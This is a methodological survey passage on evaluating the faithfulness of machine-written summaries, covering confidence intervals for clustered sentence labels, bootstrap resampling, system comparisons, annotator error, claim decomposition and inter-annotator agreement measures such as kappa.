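A common way to model the clustering is to give each summary its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. The within-summary correlation measures how alike the labels in one summary are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. With a correlation of 0.2, the model predicts that 80% of five-sentence summaries and 72% of ten-sentence summaries would be clean, compared with 73% and 54% under independence. The error from assuming independence can grow with summary length, so it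 is better to count clean summaries than to predict their share from the sentence score.

Ding and colleagues looked for such dependence in VeriGray by estimating how likely a sentence is to be faithful after a faithful sentence and after an unfaithful one. They repeated the analysis for sentences two, three and four places apart. The confidence intervals overlapped, except after No-Fact sentences, of which there were very few, and they concluded that the dependence is weak. However, overlapping intervals do not rule out a modest correlation. VeriGray's passages were also all selected for being difficult, so they may vary less in difficulty than ordinary documents do.

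### The margin of error

A score also depends on which documents happened to be in the sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, so that the observed score is an estimate of the system's score on the whole pool. The standard error describes how much that estimate would typically vary from one draw to another. For a proportion *p* of *n* independent yes/no judgments, the formulas are:

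standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

95% margin = 1.96 × standard error

For 1,000 sentences at 94%, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 1,000), or 0.0075. The margin is therefore about 1.5 percentage points, which gives an interval of 92.5% to 95.5%.

This margin is too narrow if sentences from the same summary tend to pass or fail together, because 1,000 such sentences contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of sentences in the same summary:

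clustered standard error² = standard error² + (1 ÷ *n*²) × sum of (*s*ᵢ − *p*)(*s*ⱼ − *p*)

Here *s* is 1 for a sentence that passes and 0 for one that fails, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. When 94% of sentences pass, a pair of failures adds 0.88 to the sum each time it is counted, while a pass and a failure add −0.06. Summaries with several failures therefore widen the margin considerably.

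If every summary has *m* sentences and the within-summary correlation is *r*, the correction simplifies to multiplying the margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With five sentences per summary and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is √1.8, or about 1.34, so the margin grows from 1.5 points to about 2.0. The 1,000 sentences then give the same precision as about 556 independent ones. If the labels within each summary were always identical, there would be only 200 independent observations, and the margin would be 3.3 points.

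The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and researchers should estimate the correlation from their own labels. The effect of clustering varies widely. In Miller's data from reading-comprehension tests, which ask several questions about each passage, clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one test and 1.10 times as large on another.

Averaging per summary makes the standard error easier to calculate. If each document has one summary, each summary's score is one observation, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of summaries. This already accounts for correlation between sentences in the same summary. The fully entailed rate also uses one observation per summary, but it is less precise. If 80% of 200 summaries are fully entailed, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points.

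Under the same assumptions, spreading 1,000 judgments over 500 documents with two sentences each would reduce the margin to 1.6 points, while 100 documents with ten sentences each would increase it to 2.5 points. However, each additional document needs its own list of source units, which is the part of the method that takes the most work. Judging only some of a summary's sentences would also make it impossible to calculate the fully entailed rate.

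### Resampling documents

The bootstrap is a way to estimate uncertainty without a special formula. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the larger pool and draws new samples from it. Because sentences about the same document are related, each draw must take whole documents. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a procedure for test items with several observations each, which works equally well for documents and their summary sentences:

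1. From a sample of 200 documents, draw 200 at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some documents will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For every document drawn, include all its summary sentences and their labels, repeating them if the document appears again.
3. Calculate the score for this new sample.
4. Repeat the process 1,000 times and sort the scores. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

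*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) uses the same approach to study models' explanations, with 100 repetitions. That is rather few, because only two or three results lie beyond each end of the interval, and more repetitions would take almost no extra computing time.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. Summary evaluations often have one of these complications. When summaries differ in length, both the numerator and the denominator of the pooled percentage vary, and some studies include several summaries of each document. Resampling documents handles both cases without requiring a new formula.

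### Small samples and perfect scores

Neither the simple formula nor the bootstrap is reliable for small samples. Suppose annotators check ten five-sentence summaries and find all 50 sentences entailed. Both methods give an interval of 100% to 100%, although ten summaries are too few to show that a system never makes a mistake. The formula gives this interval because the standard error is zero, and the bootstrap does because every new sample also consists entirely of entailed sentences.

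Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the usual methods on simulated data for which they knew the true score. With 100 independent questions, intervals based on the simple formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. With smaller samples, they contained it even less often. The researchers recommend either the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and still has some width when the measured score is 0% or 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all scores as equally likely.

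For 50 successes out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. This interval still assumes the sentences are independent. Applying it to the fully entailed rate is more cautious, and ten fully entailed summaries out of ten give an interval of 72% to 100%. In the simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was accurate at every sample size.

This matters more for human annotation than for most tests of language models, because people can label relatively few documents. VeriGray's 2,044 sentences come from only 412 summaries, some of which share a document.

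### Comparing two systems

Suppose two systems each summarise the same 200 documents in five sentences, with a within-summary correlation of 0.2. System A scores 94% ± 2.0 points and system B scores 91% ± 2.4 points. The intervals overlap, but the overlap alone doesn't settle whether the systems are equally good.

That comparison does not take into account that both systems summarised the same documents. If a document is difficult for both, it lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one system's score from the other's on each item and calculating the standard error of those differences. For summaries, the item has to be the document, because the systems write different sentences that can't be naturally paired.

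The gain depends on how similarly the two systems' scores vary across documents:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *c* × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the two systems' standard errors, and *c* is the correlation between their document scores. If *c* is 0, the margin for the 3-point difference is 3.1 points, so the interval includes zero. If *c* is 0.5, the margin falls to 2.2 points and the interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2, which is reasonable evidence that A is better. With the bootstrap, researchers can account for this correlation by repeatedly drawing one set of documents, calculating both systems' scores on it, and recording the difference.

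A study that compares many systems must also correct for the number of comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared nine summarisers, which gives 36 possible pairs. If all nine were equally faithful, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for analysing evaluations, includes such a correction.

Researchers can also estimate the necessary sample size in advance. Under the assumptions above, with *c* at 0.5, Miller's formula gives about 220 documents for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and roughly nine times as many for a 1-point difference. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* that UniSumEval's human labels cost over $30,000 for 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each, which also covered judgments of completeness and conciseness. At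 that price, labelling both systems' summaries would cost about $6,500 for the 3-point difference and nearly $60,000 for the 1-point difference.

Having each system write several summaries of every document can also help, because it averages out some of the randomness in the system's output. Annotators can reuse the source units, but they have to judge the additional sentences. Miller advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its output is. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variation between items.

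### Errors outside the margin

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but assumes that the labels are right. After training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were individually right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, two who agreed on a yes/no label would have been right about 92% of the time. The lower figure suggests that annotators tended to make some of the same mistakes, which adding more votes cannot remove.

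Even if annotators label 89% of sentences correctly, their errors would badly distort a high score. Suppose that 94% of a system's sentences are entailed and that annotators mislabel 11% of both the entailed sentences and the others. They would accept 89% of the entailed sentences and 11% of the others, for a score of 84.3%. Judging more sentences would narrow the interval but not correct this error. The difference between systems A and B would also shrink from 3 points to 2.3. Those accuracy figures come from question answering with long sources, and annotators may do better on short news articles. But a margin of 1.5 points means little if a study has not checked how accurate its labels are.

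The choice of documents can have an even larger effect. Lee and colleagues wanted a demanding benchmark, so they had nine models summarise 200 texts from each domain and kept 25 for which a language-model judge had found a hallucination in at least one summary. Scores on those texts measure how systems perform on difficult material and can't be used to estimate rates for ordinary documents, even with a confidence interval.

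### What a study should publish

Miller suggests giving the number of items, the number of clusters and the standard error next to every score. For summaries, a suitable result might read: "94% of 1,000 sentences entailed, from 200 summaries of 200 documents (95% interval 92% to 96%); 80% of summaries fully entailed (74% to 85%)." To reproduce such a result, other researchers also need to know:

- how the study chose its documents and whether it excluded any
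- which version of each system wrote the summaries, with what prompt and temperature, and how many summaries it wrote per document
- how the study divided summaries into sentences
- whether annotators judged against source units, the full document or both, and when they had to return to the document
- the entailment rule, including how it treats hedges, reasonable inferences and outside knowledge
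- how many sentences annotators set aside or found ambiguous, and how these affected the score
- how many people judged each sentence, and how the study combined their votes and broke ties
- whether the score is a per-summary average or a pooled percentage, and whether it includes partial credit
- how the study calculated its interval, and whether it resampled documents, summaries or sentences

Releasing the individual labels is even more useful than describing the rules. Chen and colleagues count an answer as unfaithful if any sentence in it is, but they plan to release the sentence labels so that others can combine them differently. With a table that has one row per judgment and identifies the document, system, summary, sentence and annotator, anyone could switch from averaging to pooling or from a majority vote to a unanimous one. They could also calculate a paired comparison that the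 original study left out.

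## Should annotators judge the whole summary, the sentence or the single claim?

The percentage entailed uses the sentence as its unit, but annotators could also rate a whole summary or judge each claim within a sentence. A whole-summary rating needs only one decision, while a claim-by-claim check shows exactly where an error is. The unit also affects how closely annotators agree, how many errors they find and what the percentage means.

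### Whole summaries compared with clauses

Most researchers have asked annotators for one judgment per summary. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that used datasets whose summaries averaged at least 150 words. Only 44 had people evaluate summaries of that length. Of these, 37 collected judgments of the whole summary and six of smaller units, such as sentences. Only 12 of the 44 reported how well their annotators agreed, so there was little evidence on whether the choice of unit mattered.

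The researchers then evaluated 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers both ways. Both sets included summaries written by humans and by models from around 2020 to 2022. For the whole-summary ratings, three annotators scored each story summary from 1 to 100, or each biomedical summary on a five-point scale. For the finer judgments, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation marks because they found that whole sentences contained too much information. Three annotators answered yes or no for each piece, usually a clause, and the summary's score was the percentage of yes answers.

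The table gives the average standard deviation of the three annotators' scores for the same summary, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | Whole-summary rating | Clause judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Judging individual clauses nearly halved the spread. Both methods ranked the systems the same way on the stories and on the biomedical summaries with limited copying, so they seem to measure roughly the same thing.

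However, the two tasks differed in more than the size of the unit. Different people did them, and the clause annotators also saw highlighted source passages, although highlights made little difference in the team's separate experiment. The scales differed too, since annotators using the 1 to 100 scale each had to decide what a rating of 70 meant, whereas the clause score is the percentage of clauses judged to be supported.

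### How much of the gain comes from averaging

A clause-based score averages many judgments, so it varies less than a single whole-summary rating, even if the individual judgments are no more reliable. Krishna and colleagues report agreement figures for single clauses, which can be used to estimate the size of this effect.

All three annotators gave the same answer for 82% of story clauses and 74% of biomedical clauses. When three people split on a yes/no question, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so a random pair disagreed about 12% of the story clauses and 17% of the biomedical ones. If yes counts as 100 and no as 0, the spread for one clause is:

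standard deviation = 100 × √(pairwise disagreement ÷ 2)

This gives about 24 points for stories and 29 for biomedical papers. A single clause judgment is therefore less stable than a single whole-summary rating, and clause-level scores are more stable only after averaging. Krishna and colleagues put a 24-word summary at two or three clauses, so the summaries in this experiment probably had about 20 each. If disagreements about different clauses are independent, averaging 20 of them divides the spread by √20, to 5.5 points for stories and 6.6 for biomedical papers. The measured values are somewhat higher, which would happen if some annotators were stricter throughout.

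By this rough calculation, averaging could explain the whole gain. Researchers could get the same benefit from whole-summary ratings by hiring more people. For the stories, they would need seven or eight independent raters to bring 18.5 points down to 6.8. Clause judgments are still useful because one person can make 20 of them after reading the source.

Agreement is also higher when researchers total errors over whole systems. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), annotators who marked errors in generated text reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 on individual words, counting all error types. For whole systems, alpha for incorrect facts was 0.81.

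Some evidence suggests that smaller units also make individual judgments more consistent. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85 for labels on single sentences. For verdicts on whole summaries, kappa was 0.27 among three of the researchers and 0.23 among annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. None of these figures relies on averaging, but the groups differed in more than the unit they judged.

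Despite high agreement, the sentence annotators missed some errors. After discussing their disagreements, the three researchers identified 19 unfaithful summaries that the annotators had passed, but missed 11 that the annotators had caught. The annotators missed an error in a summary of a story about Valentine's Day. The summary says the narrator dreams of finding love, but the story's romantic lines have a double meaning, and he is luring a woman home to kill her.

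### Judging a random half of the units

Twenty judgments per summary is a lot of work, so Krishna and colleagues tested whether half as many would be enough. They recalculated the scores using existing labels for a random half of each summary's clauses, with a different half for each annotator. The summaries stayed in much the same order, with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation on which 1 means an identical order) between 0.78 and 0.89, but the spread between annotators rose by 30% to 40%.

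Averaging half as many independent judgments should increase the spread by 41%, which is close to the observed increase. The match is less exact than it looks, because giving each annotator different clauses should also have added some spread.

Averaging is also consistent with the results for smaller samples. When annotators judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, the biomedical scores became less stable than whole-summary ratings. The story scores stayed more stable than the ratings at every fraction tested, down to 10%. By the calculation above, six biomedical clauses give a spread of 12.0 points, about the same as the 11.8 for ratings. Two story clauses give a spread of 17.3, slightly below the 18.5 for ratings.

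Judging half the clauses is a reasonable way to compare systems that make many errors, as the systems in this experiment did. It works less well for current models, because if only one clause in a summary is unsupported, a random half of the clauses will exclude it half the time.

### Do whole-summary labels follow the strict rule?

Most benchmarks define a faithful summary as one with no unsupported sentence. *Averaging Bias* tests whether the benchmarks' human labels follow this rule or whether annotators accept summaries that are mostly right. Because the benchmarks have only one label per summary, the researchers had five open-weight language models judge every sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). They combined the verdicts by taking either the minimum, which applies the strict rule because it is 1 only if every sentence passes, or the mean, which gives partial credit.

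If annotators follow the strict rule and the model judge is always right, the minimum equals the human label for every summary, so the two have a correlation of 1. The mean has a lower correlation. For summaries of *M* sentences that each pass independently with probability *p*, it is:

correlation of the mean = √(*M* × *p*^(*M*−1) ÷ (1 + *p* + … + *p*^(*M*−1)))

For three-sentence summaries in which each sentence is independently supported by the source with probability *p* = 0.8, the correlation between the mean and the minimum of the sentence labels is 0.89. If the mean matches the human labels for whole summaries at least as well as the minimum does, the annotators were probably not applying the strict rule that every sentence must be supported.

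This reasoning requires a fairly accurate judge, because mistakes harm the minimum more than the mean. A judge who is wrong about 10% of sentences will flag at least one sentence in 27% of fully faithful three-sentence summaries. The researchers calculated the highest error rate at which the test still works. It was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN, a collection of news summaries, and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, a mixture of other texts. For DiverSumm, which covers longer documents, and HaluEval, a set of news summaries with deliberate errors, any error rate below 50% was low enough.

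The table shows the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge overall, and the number of judges for which the mean did better. The last column comes from a manual review.

| Benchmark | Minimum | Mean | Judges favouring the mean | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
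| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The mean did better than the minimum with every judge on two benchmarks, but results were mixed on the other two. A simulation showed that small differences are hard to interpret. On DiverSumm, the mean and the minimum would do equally well even if annotators had accepted mostly faithful summaries in 40% of cases.

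The researchers manually reviewed summaries that were labelled faithful even though all five judges had flagged a sentence. One summary had Barcelona six points clear, but according to the source, their manager was six games from winning the title. Others contained leftover web text, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news". Such summaries made up 2% of those labelled faithful on AggreFact-CNN, 7% on DiverSumm, 14% on HaluEval and 40% on AggreFact-Other. The true share with errors could be higher, since these figures leave out summaries flagged by fewer than five judges.

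### Limits of the model judges

The model judges were wrong about an estimated 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the model and the benchmark, based on only 25 summaries per benchmark that the researchers labelled. On AggreFact-CNN, every judge's estimated error rate is below the 17.5% limit, but every confidence interval extends above it. The calculation also assumes that judges make both kinds of mistake equally often, although they were prompted to reject doubtful sentences. That instruction probably produced extra false alarms, which lower the minimum's correlation in particular.

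The benchmarks are a bigger problem. HaluEval gives the most precise result, but its labels are not human judgments. It assumes that the reference summaries are faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions. In AggreFact-Other, more than half of the examples are answers to questions, and the reviewer could not judge 54% of the sampled sentences, often because the software had cut them into fragments. For two of the judges, the human labels there correlated best with the maximum sentence score, but no annotator would call a text faithful just because one of its sentences is.

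AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm are better tests, but even they include labels that other researchers derived from judgments of single words or sentences. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about how people judge whole summaries.

The manual review is more convincing, although the reviewer labelled only sentences that the models had flagged, and could tell that they had been flagged. The review confirms that labels miss real errors, but doesn't show why. Annotators may have noticed an error and forgiven it, or overlooked it. Both would make labels follow the mean, since an inattentive reader is more likely to notice an error in a summary with more bad sentences. Asking annotators to judge every sentence should help in either case.

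### Errors hidden inside sentences

A long sentence can hide an error, just as a long summary can. *Averaging Bias* repeats its test at the sentence level, using about 10,000 summary sentences, each labelled by people, from TofuEval and the benchmark by Min and colleagues. A language model split each sentence into about five claims on average, and the same five judges checked every claim. In all ten comparisons, the mean of the claim verdicts matched the human sentence label better than the minimum did.

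All five judges agreed that at least one claim was unsupported in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had labelled faithful, and in 9.8% of those from the other benchmark. The researchers reviewed ten sentences from each and confirmed errors in four from TofuEval and five from the other benchmark. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another said that a resolution had passed unanimously, when the source reported only that "the ayes have it".

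If those proportions held generally, about 5% of the sentences labelled faithful would contain an error of this kind, and a reported score of 94% would really be about 89%. The 5% figure is very uncertain because the review covered only ten sentences per benchmark. For TofuEval, it could be from about 2% to 10%. The judges also raised more false alarms than they had with whole sentences, since the review confirmed fewer than half of the cases.

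Some of these errors may escape notice because they are in a less prominent part of the sentence. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) analysed the structure of 469 news summaries and found that errors were more likely in the parts lowest in the structure, which typically support or qualify a main statement.

### Claims and question-answer pairs

A sentence label does not show which part of the sentence is wrong. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of locating the error, using a news report about a man with measles who died in Swansea. A post-mortem could not establish whether measles was the main cause of death, and an inquest was due to open the following Tuesday. The generated summary is a single sentence with three errors. It says that measles killed the man, that the inquest has already been opened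 and adjourned, and that the post-mortem failed to establish how he caught the disease.

GPT-4o split this sentence into five atomic claims, and only "A post-mortem examination was conducted" is supported. "The man died of measles" counts as unsupported, although only the cause of death is in doubt.

Cattan and colleagues instead use question-answer pairs like those in QAPyramid. "Who died? A man" passes and "How someone died? From measles" fails. Seven of the 12 pairs in their example pass. The same sentence therefore scores 0% when judged whole, 20% by claim and 58% by question-answer pair. The question-answer pairs locate the errors most precisely, but a reader who saw only "58% supported" might not guess that all of the sentence's main points are wrong.

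The researchers trained crowd workers to judge about 3,100 such pairs from summaries, biographies and search-engine answers. For 27% of the events, some pairs passed and others failed, so larger units would often have mixed true and false information. Agreement was good, with a kappa between 0.67 and 0.79, compared with 0.58 for sentences and 0.35 for individual words in earlier studies the paper cites. The workers also received detailed instruction and personal feedback, so the small units may not be the only reason for the higher agreement.

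The pairs helped annotators find errors. The researchers compared their labels for 74 summaries with earlier annotations in which people had highlighted wrong words. In ten summaries without highlights, the new annotators marked a pair as unsupported. Seven of the ten had errors, two were arguable and one was a mistake by the new annotators. One of the ten summaries said that the US had suspended talks with Russia meant "to broker" a cessation of hostilities, when the source said the talks were meant "to sustain" one.

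It is less clear that question-answer pairs give a better overall score. On 37 pairs of news summaries, differences in the question-answer score correlated at 0.73 with people's judgments of which summary was more consistent with its source, compared with 0.11 for highlighted words. On 16 pairs of biographies, the correlation was 0.71 for question-answer pairs and 0.67 for atomic claims, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few pairs.

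The method covers verbs and nouns that describe events but doesn't separate adjectives, so "John's blue car" remains a single unit even if only the colour is wrong. It also doesn't check how statements relate to each other, so "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" produce the same pairs, although the order of events is reversed.

### Disagreement over how to split

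People can usually agree on where a sentence ends but find it harder to agree on what counts as one claim. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) describes the definition of a claim as contentious and proposes that a claim should be indivisible, checkable, unambiguous and understandable without its context. These requirements can conflict. For example, "The man died of measles" has to mention the man and his death to make sense alone, so it contains more than one fact.

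Agreement on how to split text into claims is moderate to good. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences from chatbot answers. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) reports 92% agreement, not corrected for chance, between annotators splitting conversations about health.

Even modest differences in how a summary is split into claims matter if the score is a percentage of claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several splitting methods to the same machine-written biographies. One method produced an average of 20.0 claims per biography and another 42.3, counting only claims that the original sentences made. The biographies' factuality scores also changed with the method.

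In the bridge summary, for example, two of the five sentences pass under the strict rule, for a score of 40%. One annotator might split the summary into seven claims, separating only the date from the cause in sentence 1 and the duration from the cost in sentence 2. Three of the seven are entailed, or 43%. Another might also list the closure and the discovery of cracks as separate claims, and divide "The city acted to protect drivers" into the action and its purpose. Six of the resulting ten claims are entailed, or 60%.

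Wanner and colleagues describe three qualities of a good split of a sentence into claims, using the false sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". A list with only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" has low coverage because it leaves out the errors. A list that adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer" has low coherence because that claim isn't in the sentence. A list that keeps "French mathematician" as one claim has low atomicity, so the true description "mathematician" fails along with the false "French".

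### What splitting costs

Splitting sentences takes time before judging starts. For *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), two annotators corrected lists of facts that a language model had drafted from its answers about video and other media. They needed 35.7 seconds per sentence, plus 48.2 seconds to settle their differences. At that pace, 1,000 summary sentences would take about 23 hours. Annotators must then judge four to six units per sentence instead of one, though they can often reuse the same evidence. Cattan and colleagues, who use question-answer pairs as units, save some work by first checking whether the source mentions each person or thing given as an answer. If it doesn't, every pair with that answer fails automatically.

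Claims can also lose their context, although current software handles this fairly well. Two of the researchers on *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 machine-split claims and found 13 that did not make sense alone and one that misrepresented the original. Annotators for *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* could switch between a claim's original wording and a version with the context restored, which makes such problems easier to spot.

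Nobody seems to have tested directly whether splitting summary sentences into claims helps people judge them more accurately. Experiments with automatic checkers have had mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and no consistent gain for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results on one dataset when each claim came with its own evidence, but not when all claims shared the same evidence. Numbered source units could help human annotators by making it easy to match evidence to each claim.

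The benefit also depends on what the label is meant to measure. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had language models compare answers with reference texts. Splitting the answer into claims was slightly more accurate than an overall verdict, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, when the wrong answers were common misconceptions. It was less accurate when the answer left out information, because the claims in an answer don't show what is missing. Splitting the reference worked much better for finding omissions on one of two datasets. By the same logic, annotators should split the summary to check faithfulness and the source to check coverage.

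### Scoring sentences and checking claims

Annotators can check individual claims but still score whole sentences. They check each claim in a sentence and mark the sentence as entailed only if every claim is supported by the source. How they split the sentence into claims then matters much less. Both ways of splitting the bridge summary give the same sentence labels and the same 40%, because a sentence with an unsupported claim fails whether the annotator lists two claims or four. The claims still have to cover the whole sentence, including words such as "after" and "because" that connect its parts.

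This approach makes false rejections more likely. If an annotator wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, about 10% of faithful five-claim sentences will fail. A second annotator should therefore review sentences that fail because of a single claim. Short sentences such as "About 12,000 vehicles use the bridge daily" don't need splitting, which limits the extra work.

Annotators should also read the whole summary after judging its sentences. Some errors become visible only then, such as events in the wrong order or a murder story summarized as if it were a romance. The annotator can record an error separately if no single sentence contains it.

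## How far do annotators agree with each other and with language-model judges?

The percentage of sentences judged entailed is only as reliable as the annotators' labels. One way to check the labels is to have two people judge the same sentences and compare their answers. But high agreement can be misleading, because when a system makes few errors, two annotators will agree on nearly every sentence even if they never agree on which ones are wrong.

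### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of sentences that both annotators label the same way. Suppose annotators A and B judge the same 100 summary sentences. Each flags five as not entailed, and they have two of those in common.

| | B: entailed | B: not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| A: entailed | 92 | 3 |
| A: not entailed | 3 | 2 |

They agree on 94 sentences, or 94%. But two people who each flagged five sentences at random would agree almost as often. They would both pass a sentence 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and both flag it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), for a total of 90.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the annotators covered:

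kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the system had been much worse and each annotator had flagged 50 sentences, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same six disagreements would give a kappa of 0.88. Kappa can therefore fall as summarisers improve, even if annotators disagree on no more sentences than before.

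Gwet's AC1, which Lee and colleagues chose for UniSumEval, estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and is 0.93 for these 100 sentences. AC1 mostly reflects the 92 sentences that nobody flagged, whereas kappa mostly reflects the eight that somebody did, which matter more in a study of hallucination.

F1 on the flagged sentences is a simpler measure: twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags. Here it is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40, and it is usually close to kappa when errors are rare. F1 on the entailed sentences is 0.97 for the same labels, so an F1 score means little unless the study specifies which label it describes. Readers can calculate any of these measures from the four counts in the table if the study publishes them.

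Both annotators would report that 95% of the sentences are entailed, even though they disagree about most of the errors, so matching scores do not show that the labels are reliable. Both may also have missed errors, because each flagged only two of the five sentences that the other flagged. If all their flags are correct and they searched independently, this overlap suggests a total of 12 or 13 errors and a true score nearer 87% than 95%.

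### Two clinicians and 772 sentences

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians independently judge medical summaries of 46 documents. The summaries were written by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The raw agreement figures below are calculated from the published counts.

| Source of the summary | Sentences | Flagged by clinician 1 / clinician 2 / both | Raw agreement | Kappa | F1 on flagged sentences |
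|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-patient conversations | 465 | 32 / 28 / 24 | 97.4% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Records of hospital stays | 228 | 12 / 6 / 4 | 95.6% | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 79 | 3 / 2 / 2 | 98.7% | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The clinicians agreed on more than 95% of sentences for every type of document. But for hospital stays, they agreed on only four of the 14 sentences that either of them flagged. The F1 scores for their agreement on supported sentences were 0.98 and 0.99, but according to the paper, these mainly reflect how common such sentences are.

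The lower figures are uncertain. The X-ray result depends on only three sentences. If clinician 2 had flagged two more of the sentences that clinician 1 flagged in the hospital records, F1 for those records would have been 0.60 instead of 0.44.

The clinicians' disagreements had a modest effect on the percentage entailed. For the conversations, their labels give 93.1% and 94.0%. For hospital stays, one clinician found twice as many errors as the other, but the percentages, 94.7% and 97.4%, still differ by less than three points. The fully entailed rate is more sensitive to disagreement. The clinicians agreed about whether a summary contained any hallucination in only 10 of 16 hospital stays, compared with 14 of 15 cases for each of the other two document types.

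### Carelessness, missing expertise and ambiguity

Annotators can disagree because one was careless, because one lacked the knowledge to understand the source, or because the sentence can reasonably be read in two ways. An agreement figure does not distinguish between these causes, although each needs a different remedy.

Carelessness can be very common among crowd workers. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, recruited 124 of them to mark errors in hotel highlights, short machine-written statements based on a hotel's description. The researchers ran three pilot studies, accepted only native English speakers with approval rates above 90%, and paid a bonus to workers who passed two attention checks. In one check, the description was of a hotel in Dubai, but the highlight mentioned views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of the workers passed.

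In-house experts reviewed 60 of the errors that workers had marked and found nothing wrong in 32 of them. False alarms were more common with longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers marked a detail as an error when they could not find it quickly, even though the instructions encouraged them to search the text. A careless annotator can therefore lower a percentage entailed as well as raise it. The campaign cost almost £800. The researchers concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgments.

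That conclusion is too strong to draw from one campaign, since Cattan and colleagues got good agreement from crowd workers after giving them detailed instruction and personal feedback. But the campaign does show that approval ratings and bonuses do not replace training. Attention checks only detect annotators who miss glaring errors. Two language models in the hotel study, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the check but were unreliable on subtler errors.

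Attentive annotators may still lack the expertise to judge a summary. If a hospital note says that a patient "had an MI" and the summary says that the patient had a heart attack, an annotator who does not know the abbreviation may flag a faithful sentence. Adding annotators who also do not know it would not help. But a specialist can supply a missing fact from memory without noticing that the note does not mention it.

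Screening and training annotators will not remove ambiguity, because it comes from the text or the rules. In an earlier set of 120 hotel highlights, about 20 people judged each highlight after the researchers had excluded those who failed an attention check. The researchers treated the remaining disagreement as information, and instead of a single verdict they recorded the percentage of people who saw a hallucination. This is sensible only if the screening works, because otherwise the percentage partly measures how many people were not paying attention.

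If annotators record the source units behind each verdict, they can compare those units after a disagreement to tell the three causes apart. The cause was an oversight if one annotator had missed a unit and immediately changes the label, and missing knowledge if one needs a term explained. If both understand the evidence and still disagree, the sentence is probably ambiguous or the guidelines don't cover it. Reporting how often each cause occurs is more informative than reporting kappa alone.

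### What studies leave out

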